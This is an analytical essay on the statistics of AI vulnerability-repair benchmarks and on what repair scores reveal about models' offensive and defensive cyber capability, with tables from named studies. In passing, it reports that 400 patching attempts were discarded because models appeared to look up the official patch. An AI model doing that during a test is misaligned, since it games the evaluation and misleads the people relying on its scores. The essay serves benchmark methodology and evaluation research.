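PatchEval has 230 runnable tasks. Because the pool is finite, the standard error for a random draw of 20 tasks is only 4% smaller than it would be with an unlimited pool, and for a draw of 60 it is 14% smaller. With all 230 tasks, no error from sampling tasks remains, although another run of the same model could give a different score.

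The finite population correction does not apply if the aim is to learn about flaws outside the benchmark. Miller treats a test's questions as a draw from a much larger, unseen population of possible questions, so on that view even a full run leaves sampling error. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 193 of the 230 tasks in the revised PatchEval, and as a benchmark score that 83.9% has no sampling error. As an estimate for a wider population of similar flaws, it has a Wilson interval of 79% to 88%, provided that the 230 tasks resemble a random draw from that population.

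### More tasks or more attempts

Running each task several times gives more data, but it reduces only one of two sources of error. The score depends on which tasks are in the subset, and it also varies between attempts at the same task. Miller separates the two. For n tasks with k attempts each:

```
variance of the pass rate = between-task variance / n
                          + within-task variance / (n × k)
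```

The variance of a measured pass rate is the square of its standard error. It has a between-task term, which depends on how widely the tasks' success rates are spread, and a within-task term, which depends on how much the outcome of a single task changes between attempts. More attempts per task shrink only the within-task term.

Suppose a model's average pass rate is 50% and the success rates of individual tasks have a standard deviation of 0.3. (If the rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, as in one of Miller's examples, the standard deviation would be 0.29.) The total variance is 0.25, of which 0.3², or 0.09, is between tasks and the remaining 0.16 is within tasks. The table shows the standard error in percentage points.

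| Tasks | 1 attempt each | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20.4 | 15.5 | 13.3 | 12.2 |
| 20 | 11.2 | 8.5 | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| 60 | 6.5 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 3.9 |

Sixty runs give a standard error of 6.5 points with one attempt at each of 60 tasks, 8.5 points with three attempts at each of 20 tasks, and 13.3 points with ten attempts at each of six tasks. With only six tasks, more attempts cannot bring the error below about 12 points.

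For current agents, repeated attempts may help even less. When Liu and Han reran coding agents unchanged, a median of 13% of outcomes on hard tasks changed. Two attempts at a task with success rate p differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the within-task variance, so that variance was about 0.065. If the average pass rate was near 50%, the between-task variance was about 0.185, nearly three times as large. Unlimited reruns of 20 such tasks would lower the standard error only from 11.2 to 9.6 points. These were ordinary coding tasks, and the balance between the two variances may differ for security repairs.

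Repeated attempts are still useful for measuring how reliably a model repairs particular flaws, such as those in a company's own software. The between-task term then no longer matters, because those flaws are the whole population of interest.

### FLAWED: 6,080 patches for six vulnerabilities

The difference between tasks and attempts is central to a study called FLAWED, short for "Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects". 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports results for 6,080 patches, far more than most repair studies, but they address only six vulnerabilities:

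- a way to gain administrator rights in the Linux kernel, known as "Copy Fail"
- a memory error in the Chrome browser
- flaws that let attackers run code in the message broker ActiveMQ, the mail server Exim, the programming framework Spring AI and Google's Gemini CLI.

*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, uses six vulnerabilities. Each had to be a serious flaw in open-source software, with an official fix that made substantial changes in several places. All six became public between March 26 and May 12, 2026, so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Because these are hard cases picked by hand, the average result on them does not estimate performance on typical vulnerabilities.

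The researchers tested ChatGPT 5.5 in Codex and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, both with the access their developers give to security professionals. Each agent worked in three ways: in one attempt, in repeated attempts with an automatic check, or by exploring freely. The researchers used nine prompts for each way of working, some with correct information about the vulnerability and some with wrong information. Each model produced 20 patches for every combination of prompt and way of working, which made 540 patches per vulnerability and 6,480 across both models and all six vulnerabilities. The researchers removed 400 attempts in which the model appeared to have looked for the official patch.

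| Outcome | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and kept the program's behaviour | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

If the 6,080 patches were independent, the interval around 26.0% would be only 25% to 27%. But the patches cover only six vulnerabilities, with about a thousand patches for each, and 1Password reports that success varied considerably between vulnerabilities. If the six success rates have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error is about 12 percentage points, 22 times what it would be for independent patches. The 6,080 patches would then be about as informative as one patch for each of 13 vulnerabilities. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error would still be 8 points.

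Generating and checking the patches cost about $16,000, at $2.11 per attempt for ChatGPT 5.5 and $2.81 for Opus 4.8. The researchers could have estimated the average better by making fewer attempts on more vulnerabilities, though preparing each new vulnerability also takes skilled work.

The study is better suited to measuring the effect of the prompt, because each vulnerability appears under every prompt and its difficulty affects all of them. Underhill (2026), in *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, gives the fix-success rates by quality of guidance:

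| Guidance about the fix | Fix-success rate |
|---|---|
| Correct | 65.0% |
| None | 50.4% |
| Wrong | 15.2% |

Models often followed wrong guidance even when the evidence they gathered contradicted it. The 65.0% apparently includes patches that fixed the flaw but changed other behaviour, so it is not directly comparable with the 26.0% above. Counting only patches that fixed the flaw without changing other behaviour, 1Password reports 31% with correct guidance.

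A 50-point gap between correct and wrong guidance is unlikely to be due to chance in the grading or a few odd runs. It is less certain how far the gap extends to other vulnerabilities. If guidance made no difference, results for all six vulnerabilities would still move in the same direction one time in 32, so even a perfectly consistent effect across six is only moderate evidence about vulnerabilities in general.

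Grading errors also come in clusters. The two models graded each other's patches as well as their own, and the researchers averaged the grades. According to flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile critique that cites the paper's later sections, the automatic grades matched the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time. For Copy Fail, one of the six vulnerabilities, the official fix used as the answer key had a bug, which the maintainers corrected in their next change. The same bug appeared in 248 of the 783 patches for that flaw, about a third, and the graders flagged it in 24. Grading more patches does not average out errors like these, because the patches share the same faulty answer key.

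1Password sells security products, and the finding that AI patches need expert review may suit its business. Some critics have interests too. *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (Hussain, 2026) links to a post in which the security company Trail of Bits calls the benchmark misleading. Trail of Bits was OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet, a patching programme that the FLAWED paper criticises. Hussain, who once worked for Trail of Bits, adds that the FLAWED paper contains arithmetic errors and overlooks earlier research such as AutoPatchBench. 1Password has published all 6,480 patches, so other researchers can regrade them and calculate how widely the six success rates differ.

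### Comparing two models on the same tasks

In Gatti Pinheiro's study, GPT-5.5 passed 30 of 60 runs and Laguna M.1 passed 19. Both models attempted the same tasks, and a task that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Comparing the results task by task removes much of the effect of this shared difficulty. Readers often check instead whether the two models' intervals overlap, which does not account for it. Here the intervals are 38% to 62% and 21% to 44% if the runs are treated as independent, so they overlap.

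| | Laguna M.1 passed | Laguna M.1 failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 passed | 14 | 16 |
| GPT-5.5 failed | 5 | 25 |

The two models' results differed in 21 of the 60 runs. GPT-5.5 alone passed 16 of these, and Laguna M.1 alone passed 5. The other 39 runs, in which both passed or both failed, don't show which model is better. Pairing the results lowers the standard error of the 18-point gap from 8.8 to 7.3 points and needs no further runs. Miller recommends the paired comparison wherever possible.

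McNemar's test asks how surprising a split like 16 to 5 would be if the models were equally good and each exclusive win were a coin toss. With b and c for the two numbers of exclusive wins, the version with a continuity correction (a small adjustment for whole numbers) is:

```
z = (|b − c| − 1) / √(b + c)
```

For 16 and 5, z is 10/√21, or 2.18. The p-value is the chance of a split at least this uneven if the models were equally good. A two-sided p-value includes uneven splits in either direction, while a one-sided p-value includes only those in favour of a model named in advance. By convention, researchers call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

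Recalculating the four significant differences in *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* from the exclusive wins shows that the published p-values are one-sided:

| Comparison | Exclusive wins | Published p | Two-sided McNemar p | Two-sided exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Laguna M.1 | 16 to 5 | 0.015 | 0.029 | 0.027 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, Laguna M.1 | 14 to 4 | 0.017 | 0.034 | 0.031 |
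| GPT-5.5, Laguna XS.2 | 16 to 6 | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.052 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, Laguna XS.2 | 15 to 6 | 0.040 | 0.081 | 0.078 |

The last column uses exact coin-toss probabilities instead of an approximation. The two comparisons with Laguna XS.2 are no longer significant under either two-sided test.

A one-sided test is legitimate if the researcher decided before seeing the results that only a win for one side would count. Gatti Pinheiro describes no such decision, and a win for the Laguna models would have been just as interesting, so the two-sided values are appropriate. The 0.05 threshold is only a convention, and 0.052 is nearly as strong evidence as 0.049. More importantly, all four results are weaker than the published values suggest.

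If two models disagree on five tasks and the same model passes all five, the coin-toss calculation gives a two-sided p-value of 2 × 0.5⁵, or 0.0625. With six such tasks it is 0.031. Two models with one attempt per task must therefore differ by at least six passes before the gap can be significant at the 0.05 level, whatever the size of the benchmark. With six tasks, one model would have to pass them all and the other fail them all.

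Several published rankings depend on smaller leads. With the advisory, GPT-5.5 repaired four more of the 20 CVEs than Laguna XS.2. On PatchBench, by Shen and colleagues, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol solved 126 of the 213 tasks and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 solved 121. Even with that many tasks, a lead of five does not show that Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol is better.

### Sixty runs on twenty vulnerabilities

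McNemar's test treats the 60 runs per model as 60 independent tasks, but they cover 20 CVEs, each described in three ways. A model that lacks the knowledge to repair a flaw is likely to fail under all three descriptions, so the second and third runs on a CVE add less information than runs on new CVEs would.

Statisticians measure this loss by the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance. For m runs per cluster it is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ (rho) is the correlation between runs in the same cluster. With three descriptions per CVE:

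```
design effect = 1 + 2ρ
```

If ρ is 0, the 60 runs are as informative as runs on 60 separate CVEs. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 2 and they are equivalent to 30 independent runs. If ρ is 1, every description of the same CVE gives the same result, and they are equivalent to 20. The standard deviation of 0.3 in the earlier example corresponds to a ρ of 0.09/0.25, or 0.36, so 60 runs on 20 tasks would be equivalent to about 35 independent ones.

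When two models are compared, the relevant ρ is the correlation between their differences in outcome on the same CVE. Dividing z by the square root of the design effect gives an approximate correction. The strongest result, 16 to 5, stops being significant once ρ exceeds about 0.12, and 14 to 4 once it exceeds about 0.09. The actual correlation could be above or below these values. Gatti Pinheiro's run-by-run results are public, so a researcher could avoid guessing ρ by adding up each model's passes on each CVE and comparing the 20 pairs of totals.

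Ignoring clusters can make the standard error far too small. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. Grouping the questions by passage made the standard error three times as large.

Tasks from the same software project form clusters too. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect of this clustering on SWE-bench Verified, using the published results of 129 systems on 500 ordinary bugs from 12 projects. The study repeatedly drew 40 tasks and calculated the pass rate. The standard deviation of the pass rate was 7.1 points when the tasks were drawn at random and 9.0 points when 20 came from each of two projects, so 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much precision as 26 random ones. Drawing five tasks from each of eight projects was slightly more precise than drawing 40 at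 random.

The loss on SWE-bench was moderate because a task's project explained only about 3% of the variation in outcomes for a typical system, and much of that effect came from some projects having harder tasks. Nobody has published the same figure for a vulnerability repair benchmark, but SEC-bench draws more than half of its original 200 tasks from four projects, so its loss could be similar.

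A sample from very few projects is not enough to estimate how much projects differ. Qiu also calculated 95% intervals by resampling whole projects from the 40 tasks. When the tasks came from only two projects, these intervals contained the full score 53% of the time. Qiu raised this to about 95% by taking the correlation from ten earlier systems and using it to widen the ordinary interval. Evaluators of a new model could do the same with published task-by-task results from older models.

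### Several comparisons at once

Comparing five models in pairs takes ten tests. If all five were equally good and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The tests are not independent, since each model appears in four of them, but the chance of at least one false positive is still well above 5%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. For ten pairs the threshold becomes 0.005, and none of the four differences has a p-value close to that. If Gatti Pinheiro had planned only the four comparisons between OpenAI and Laguna models, the threshold would be 0.0125, and none of the two-sided p-values would be that low either.

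This does not show that the models are equally good. The three OpenAI models passed 85 of their 180 runs (47%), and the two Laguna models passed 39 of 120 (33%). Each OpenAI model scored higher than both Laguna models. The data suggest a real difference in this harness but do not establish one. A single comparison of the two families, planned in advance and calculated by CVE, would have been a stronger test than four comparisons of individual models.

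The number of pairs to compare grows quickly with the number of agents. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) describes a test of ten agents, each a combination of model and harness, on 63 crashes from the AIxCC final. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so comparing every pair at the 5% significance level without correction would produce about two false alarms on average, even if the agents were equally good.

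### How many tasks a comparison needs

Researchers can estimate the necessary number of tasks before they run anything. It depends on the gap they want to detect and on d, the share of tasks that one model passes and the other fails. It also depends on the power, the chance that the test will find a gap that really exists, for which 80% is a common target. With a two-sided threshold of 0.05 and a gap of δ:

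```
n = ( 1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − δ²) )² / δ²
```

In Gatti Pinheiro's four comparisons, the two models had different outcomes on 30% to 37% of the runs. With d at 30%:

| Gap to detect | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 20 points | about 56 |
| 10 points | about 230 |
| 5 points | about 940 |

Sixty tasks are therefore enough to detect a gap of about 20 points, and 20 tasks are too few to detect anything but an extreme difference. PatchEval's 230 runnable tasks are just enough to detect a 10-point gap, and PatchBench's 213 are slightly too few. None of the repair benchmarks described so far has enough runnable tasks to detect a 5-point gap at this level of disagreement. Clustering by project or a correction for several comparisons would further raise the number of tasks needed.

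Comparing two systems takes fewer tasks when their outcomes differ less often. If two versions of the same agent have different outcomes on only 10% of tasks, about 310 tasks are enough to detect a 5-point gap. Repeated attempts can also help by removing disagreements that come from luck. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions and large variation between attempts, going from one to ten attempts per question lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The benefit would be smaller for agents that give nearly the same result each time.

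Gatti Pinheiro estimates that it would take roughly 700 tasks to detect a meaningful difference between models from the same company. The formula gives that number for a gap of about 6 points when d is 30%. For the 6.7-point gap observed between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, the formula gives about 530 tasks at the same d, or 700 if d is 40%. The estimate is therefore reasonable if it means 700 different vulnerabilities. But the study counts its 60 runs per model as 60 tasks. If the 700 are runs of the same kind, they cover only about 233 CVEs, with three descriptions each, which would be too few unless the three results for each CVE were uncorrelated.

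## What does a repair score say about a model's cybersecurity capability?

Repair is one of at least five skills in software security. When a benchmark supplies the flaw, a high score shows little about whether the model could find new flaws or use them in an attack. A low score is weak evidence that the model lacks these abilities, because refusals, an unsuitable harness or strict tests can also lower the score.

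### Five skills

| Skill | What the model has to do | Role in a repair task that supplies a PoC |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Identify a flaw that nobody has pointed out | Already done |
| Triggering | Produce an input that sets off the flaw | Already done |
| Exploiting | Turn the flaw into something an attacker can use, such as running their own code | Not needed |
| Repairing | Remove the flaw and keep the program working | The task itself |
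| Multi-step attack | Combine many actions to take over a network | Not needed |

An agent given a PoC and a crash report still has to trace the cause and write the fix. If it gets only a written description, it must also locate the faulty code, and if it gets only the repository, it must first discover the vulnerability.

Triggering a flaw is an early step towards exploiting it. *ExploitBench* (2026) tests agents on known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and gives credit for each stage from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, used it to test Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 scored 32% but did not reach the final stage in any of the 41 tasks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The strongest models reached it in 20 tasks on average.

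### BountyBench: three skills on the same flaws

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared how well agents detect, exploit and patch flaws, using 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. In the detection task, the agent received a codebase and had to find any one flaw in it and demonstrate that flaw with a working exploit. In the exploit and patch tasks, the agent received details of a specific flaw. A patch succeeded if it stopped the known exploit and the program still passed its health checks and tests.

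One flaw was in Lunary, a platform for AI developers. Any user could delete another organisation's projects because the code never checked who owned them. A successful patch added one condition to the database command, so that it deleted only projects belonging to the user's organisation.

Each of the eight agents had up to three attempts per task. The models are now obsolete.

| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
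|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| Codex, o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Custom agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| Custom agent, GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| Custom agent, DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 37.5% | 50.0% |
| Custom agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| Custom agent, o3 | 0.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |

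Codex with o4-mini tied for first in patching but came last in exploitation. Across the eight agents, the correlation between the two rankings is only about 0.13.

The harness explains much of this. Moving o3 from the custom agent to Codex raised its patches from 14 to 36 of the 40, but its exploits only from 15 to 19. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 11 more patches but 4 fewer exploits in Claude Code than in the custom agent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the file-reading and editing tools in Codex and Claude Code help with patching but not necessarily with exploitation.

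### Supplying or withholding the flaw

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026; a different team from EviRepair's) measured how much harder the work becomes when the agent must also find the flaw. The benchmark has 920 past flaws from 139 open-source projects. In one setting, the agent receives the PoC and crash log and only has to write the patch. In the other, it receives only the code and a working build environment, and must find a flaw, trigger it and repair it. Any flaw counts in this second setting, including one the researchers did not know about.

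| Agent | Repairs the supplied flaw | Finds and triggers a flaw | Finds, triggers and repairs a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 67.9% | 65.9% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 39.7% | 37.9% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 47.4% | 43.8% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 85.8% | 66.3% | 62.6% |

With a limit of $10 per task, the three agents' repair rates differ by 4 points, while their rates of finding and triggering a flaw differ by 28. Much of the 28-point gap comes from the budget. Removing the limit raised Opus 4.6's rate of finding and triggering flaws by 27 points, but its repair rate by less than 2. A test with an ample budget for repair can therefore greatly understate a model's ability to find flaws.

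Once an agent had triggered a flaw, it nearly always produced a passing patch; GPT-5.4 did so in 97% of cases. But only about a third of GPT-5.4's full successes also stopped the benchmark's original PoC. In the rest, it had apparently found and fixed a different flaw, and finding any flaw is easier than finding a particular one. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the checks also accept some shallow patches.

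ZeroDayBench varies the amount of help in smaller steps. Its builders took 22 serious flaws from real CVEs and moved them into different open-source programs, so a remembered patch would not fit the new code. Agents attempt the flaws at five levels of information, from none to full guidance. Cyber LLM Benchmark Hub's *ZeroDayBench* (2026) lists the pass rates for three models:

| Information level | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
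|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-day (none) | 12.8% | 14.4% | 12.1% |
| CWE | 32.9% | 32.9% | 18.0% |
| Post-exploit | 60.7% | 43.0% | 36.6% |
| One-day | 78.0% | 74.6% | 44.7% |
| Full information | 95.7% | 76.2% | 58.8% |

Sonnet 4.5 leads Grok 4.1 Fast by 37 points when the models are given full information about the flaws, but all three models are within 2.3 points of each other, or about half a flaw out of 22, when they are given none. A ranking based on fully described flaws would therefore not be a useful guide to which of these models is best at finding them.

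Telling the model what the flaw is can also determine whether repair looks easier or harder than exploitation. EVMbench tests agents on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports that agents do best at exploitation, the reverse of the result for Codex and Claude Code on BountyBench. GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 72% of the flaws but fixed only 41.5%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. In EVMbench's patching task, agents must find the flaw before they can fix it. When the prompt named the faulty mechanism, GPT-5.2 passed 90.2% of the patching tasks. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) cites this result as a reason to leave patching out of its own tests.

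Newer models do much better than older ones when they aren't given a description of the flaw. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) has 250 tasks, made by planting flaws of 185 types in real open-source projects. The agent receives the repository and an account of the threats the system faces, but not the type, location or number of flaws. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 67.1% of the tasks on a single attempt, and three other models were within three points. This is much stronger evidence that a model can find flaws than a high score on tasks that supply a crash. The benchmark still differs from a real audit, since every repository contains a planted flaw and the agent loses no points for harmless but unnecessary edits.

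### CyberBench's two tracks

CyberBench's patching track supplies the PoC and the crash report. Its PoC track supplies the source code and the compiled program, but no description of the flaw.

The combined scores that Vals AI published on November 5, 2026 allow a rough comparison of PoC and patch results. All 48 scores are consistent with a plain average of the two tracks' pass rates, so each could come from only a few combinations of PoCs and patches. GPT-6 Astra's 41.07%, for example, is consistent with 0 PoCs and 46 patches. Six of the eight models that scored below 50% have scores consistent with zero PoCs. A score in that range would match zero PoCs by coincidence only about one time in 15, so some of these models almost certainly produced none.

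| Model | Combined score | Likely PoCs (of 60) | Likely patches (of 56) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wonder | 80.4% | 45 | 48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.3% | 38 | 50 |
| Kimi K3 | 75.2% | 41 | 46 |
| Mercury 2.5 | 45.5% | 1 | 50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% | 0 | 46 |

These splits are inferences. Fifteen more PoCs and 14 fewer patches would give the same combined score, although Wonder would then need a perfect score on the PoC track. If the splits are right, the five models patch almost equally well, and nearly all of the difference in their combined scores comes from triggering vulnerabilities.

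Refusals, which CyberBench counts as failures, probably explain GPT-6 Astra's result. Its runs averaged about 4 minutes, compared with 11 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes it as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software. Mercury 2.5 averaged 19 minutes per task, so blanket refusal is less likely to explain its result. It may be able to repair a crash it is given but rarely able to cause one.

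### What high and low scores support

Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol scored 97.3% on SEC-bench in tests by Shen and colleagues, which shows that it can almost always stop a known crash in a C or C++ program when given a PoC and a crash report. The score is not evidence about whether it can find or exploit vulnerabilities, because the task requires neither.

A low repair score can result from the agent setup, refusals or access restrictions, as well as from inability. Judged only by its 35% with the custom agent in BountyBench, o3 would look like a poor patcher. In the same study, Codex with o3 refused 14.1% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 leads CWE-bench but ranks 40th of 48 on CyberBench without verified access. A low score is better evidence of inability when transcripts show that the agent tried, had suitable tools and enough time, and wrote patches that reviewers also reject. Even then, it is evidence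 about repair, not about other skills such as exploitation. The best exploiter in BountyBench patched only 60% of the same flaws.

Repair results are arguably still informative about general security skill. A model can't remove the cause of a flaw without working out why the program fails, and an attacker needs much of the same understanding. ExploitBench gives agents the official fix to start from. The skills also tend to improve together. In CyberGym-E2E, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex scored 58.5% at repair and 30.2% at finding and triggering flaws, while GPT-5.4 scored 87.1% and 67.9%, though on a larger set of tasks.

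The opposing case is that repair mostly measures general software engineering skill. In BountyBench, coding tools raised patching scores without reliably raising exploitation scores. The fixes are also often small. The median reference fix in CyberGym-E2E changes seven lines in one file. A programmer with no security training could have written the Lunary patch after reading the vulnerability report.

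How much a repair depends on security knowledge varies by task. When a crash report points to the faulty function, ordinary debugging is usually enough. Security knowledge matters more when the cause is far from the crash, as in PatchBench, or when nobody has described the flaw. Running the same agents on ordinary bugs from the same projects, with equally detailed reports, would show how much a security repair score adds to a general coding score.

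### What developers and governments test

In September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its own risk framework. A model reaches this level if it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets from a general goal. The tests behind the decision included:

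| Test | What it measures | GPT-6 Astra's result |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploiting known flaws in V8 | 100% |
| SRE-Bench | Analysing programs without their source code | 99.2% of 262 tasks, with four attempts |
| Sandbox Bench | Finding and exploiting flaws in software like OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 |
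| CyScenarioBench | Long attack scenarios | 9 of 10 solved at least once |

The outside evaluator Irregular ran the last two. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but reports no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI also used ExploitGym, which tests exploitation, and SEC-bench Pro, which tests finding flaws in JavaScript engines and is easy to confuse with SEC-bench.

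None of these tests measures repair. The system card covers patching in its section on safeguards, where OpenAI checks that its restrictions do not block useful defensive work. With Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for defenders, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both completed 100% of a set of tasks in finding, analysing and patching flaws. This result is evidence that the safeguards allow such work, and it played no part in the "Critical" classification.

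The British and American institutes also left repair out of their assessment of Kimi K3. They used ExploitBench and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best US models reached step 28.5. The institutes switched off the US companies' system-level safeguards for these tests to measure the models' maximum capability.

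Kimi K3 scored within about a point of GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberBench but far below the strongest models at exploitation, so anyone judging its offensive capability by its CyberBench score would probably have overestimated it.

Leaving repair out of an evaluation makes sense when the question is how much harm an attacker could do with the model, but the results then don't show how much the model could help defenders. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues argue that defensive ability needs its own tests because running an exploit shows that it works, while a patch that stops one attack may leave others open. Defenders also have to fix every flaw, because an attacker needs only one.

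### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Experience outside benchmarks suggests that fixing flaws is harder than finding them, the opposite of what benchmarks suggest. In May 2026, Anthropic said that flaws were relatively easy to find but difficult to fix, and called this a major challenge, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). Its model Claude Mythos Preview had by then reported 23,019 issues in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic and six security firms had assessed 1,752 of the more serious ones and judged over 90% of those to be real.

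The share of flaws fixed depends heavily on the denominator:

| Date | Flaws counted | Number | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Serious flaws reported to maintainers | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| November 2026 | Unique, validated flaws in Anthropic's public register | 5,276 | 217 | 4.1% |
| November 2026 | All findings | 37,966 | 217 | 0.6% |

The May figures come from The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*, and the November ones from Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The 0.6% is a poor measure of repair because maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) identified human review as the bottleneck and reported that the company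 had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates by hand.

But 4,866 flaws already reported to maintainers remained unfixed in November, which slow reporting does not explain. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 15 more fixes since September. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and its analysis is openly critical, though the counts come from Anthropic's own register. Many of the reports were recent, and the register may miss fixes that maintainers made without telling Anthropic.

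Maintainers' limited time is probably a large part of the problem. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports, and serious flaws took about two weeks to patch on average. Mozilla, which has paid security staff, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the same model.

Maintainers also reject many reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 from Anthropic and had analysed 34 by early November. He found that 19 of those were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low-severity ones. These results are consistent with the earlier validation rate of over 90%, which came from a different sample that experts had assessed, but they show that the rate may not hold for every project.

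The field figures and the benchmark scores are compatible because they measure different work. A benchmark agent repairs a confirmed flaw and is finished when the tests pass. A maintainer has to check that the report is real, decide how the program should behave, review the patch and release a new version. Finding flaws is also easier in the field, where any flaw in any of more than 1,000 projects counts.

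The counts therefore confirm that vulnerabilities in open-source software have been found faster than they have been fixed. They don't show that AI models write bad patches, because they don't include whether a person or a model wrote each fix, or how many AI-written patches maintainers rejected. Testing whether benchmark scores predict useful repairs would require that information, as well as how much maintainers changed each patch before accepting it.
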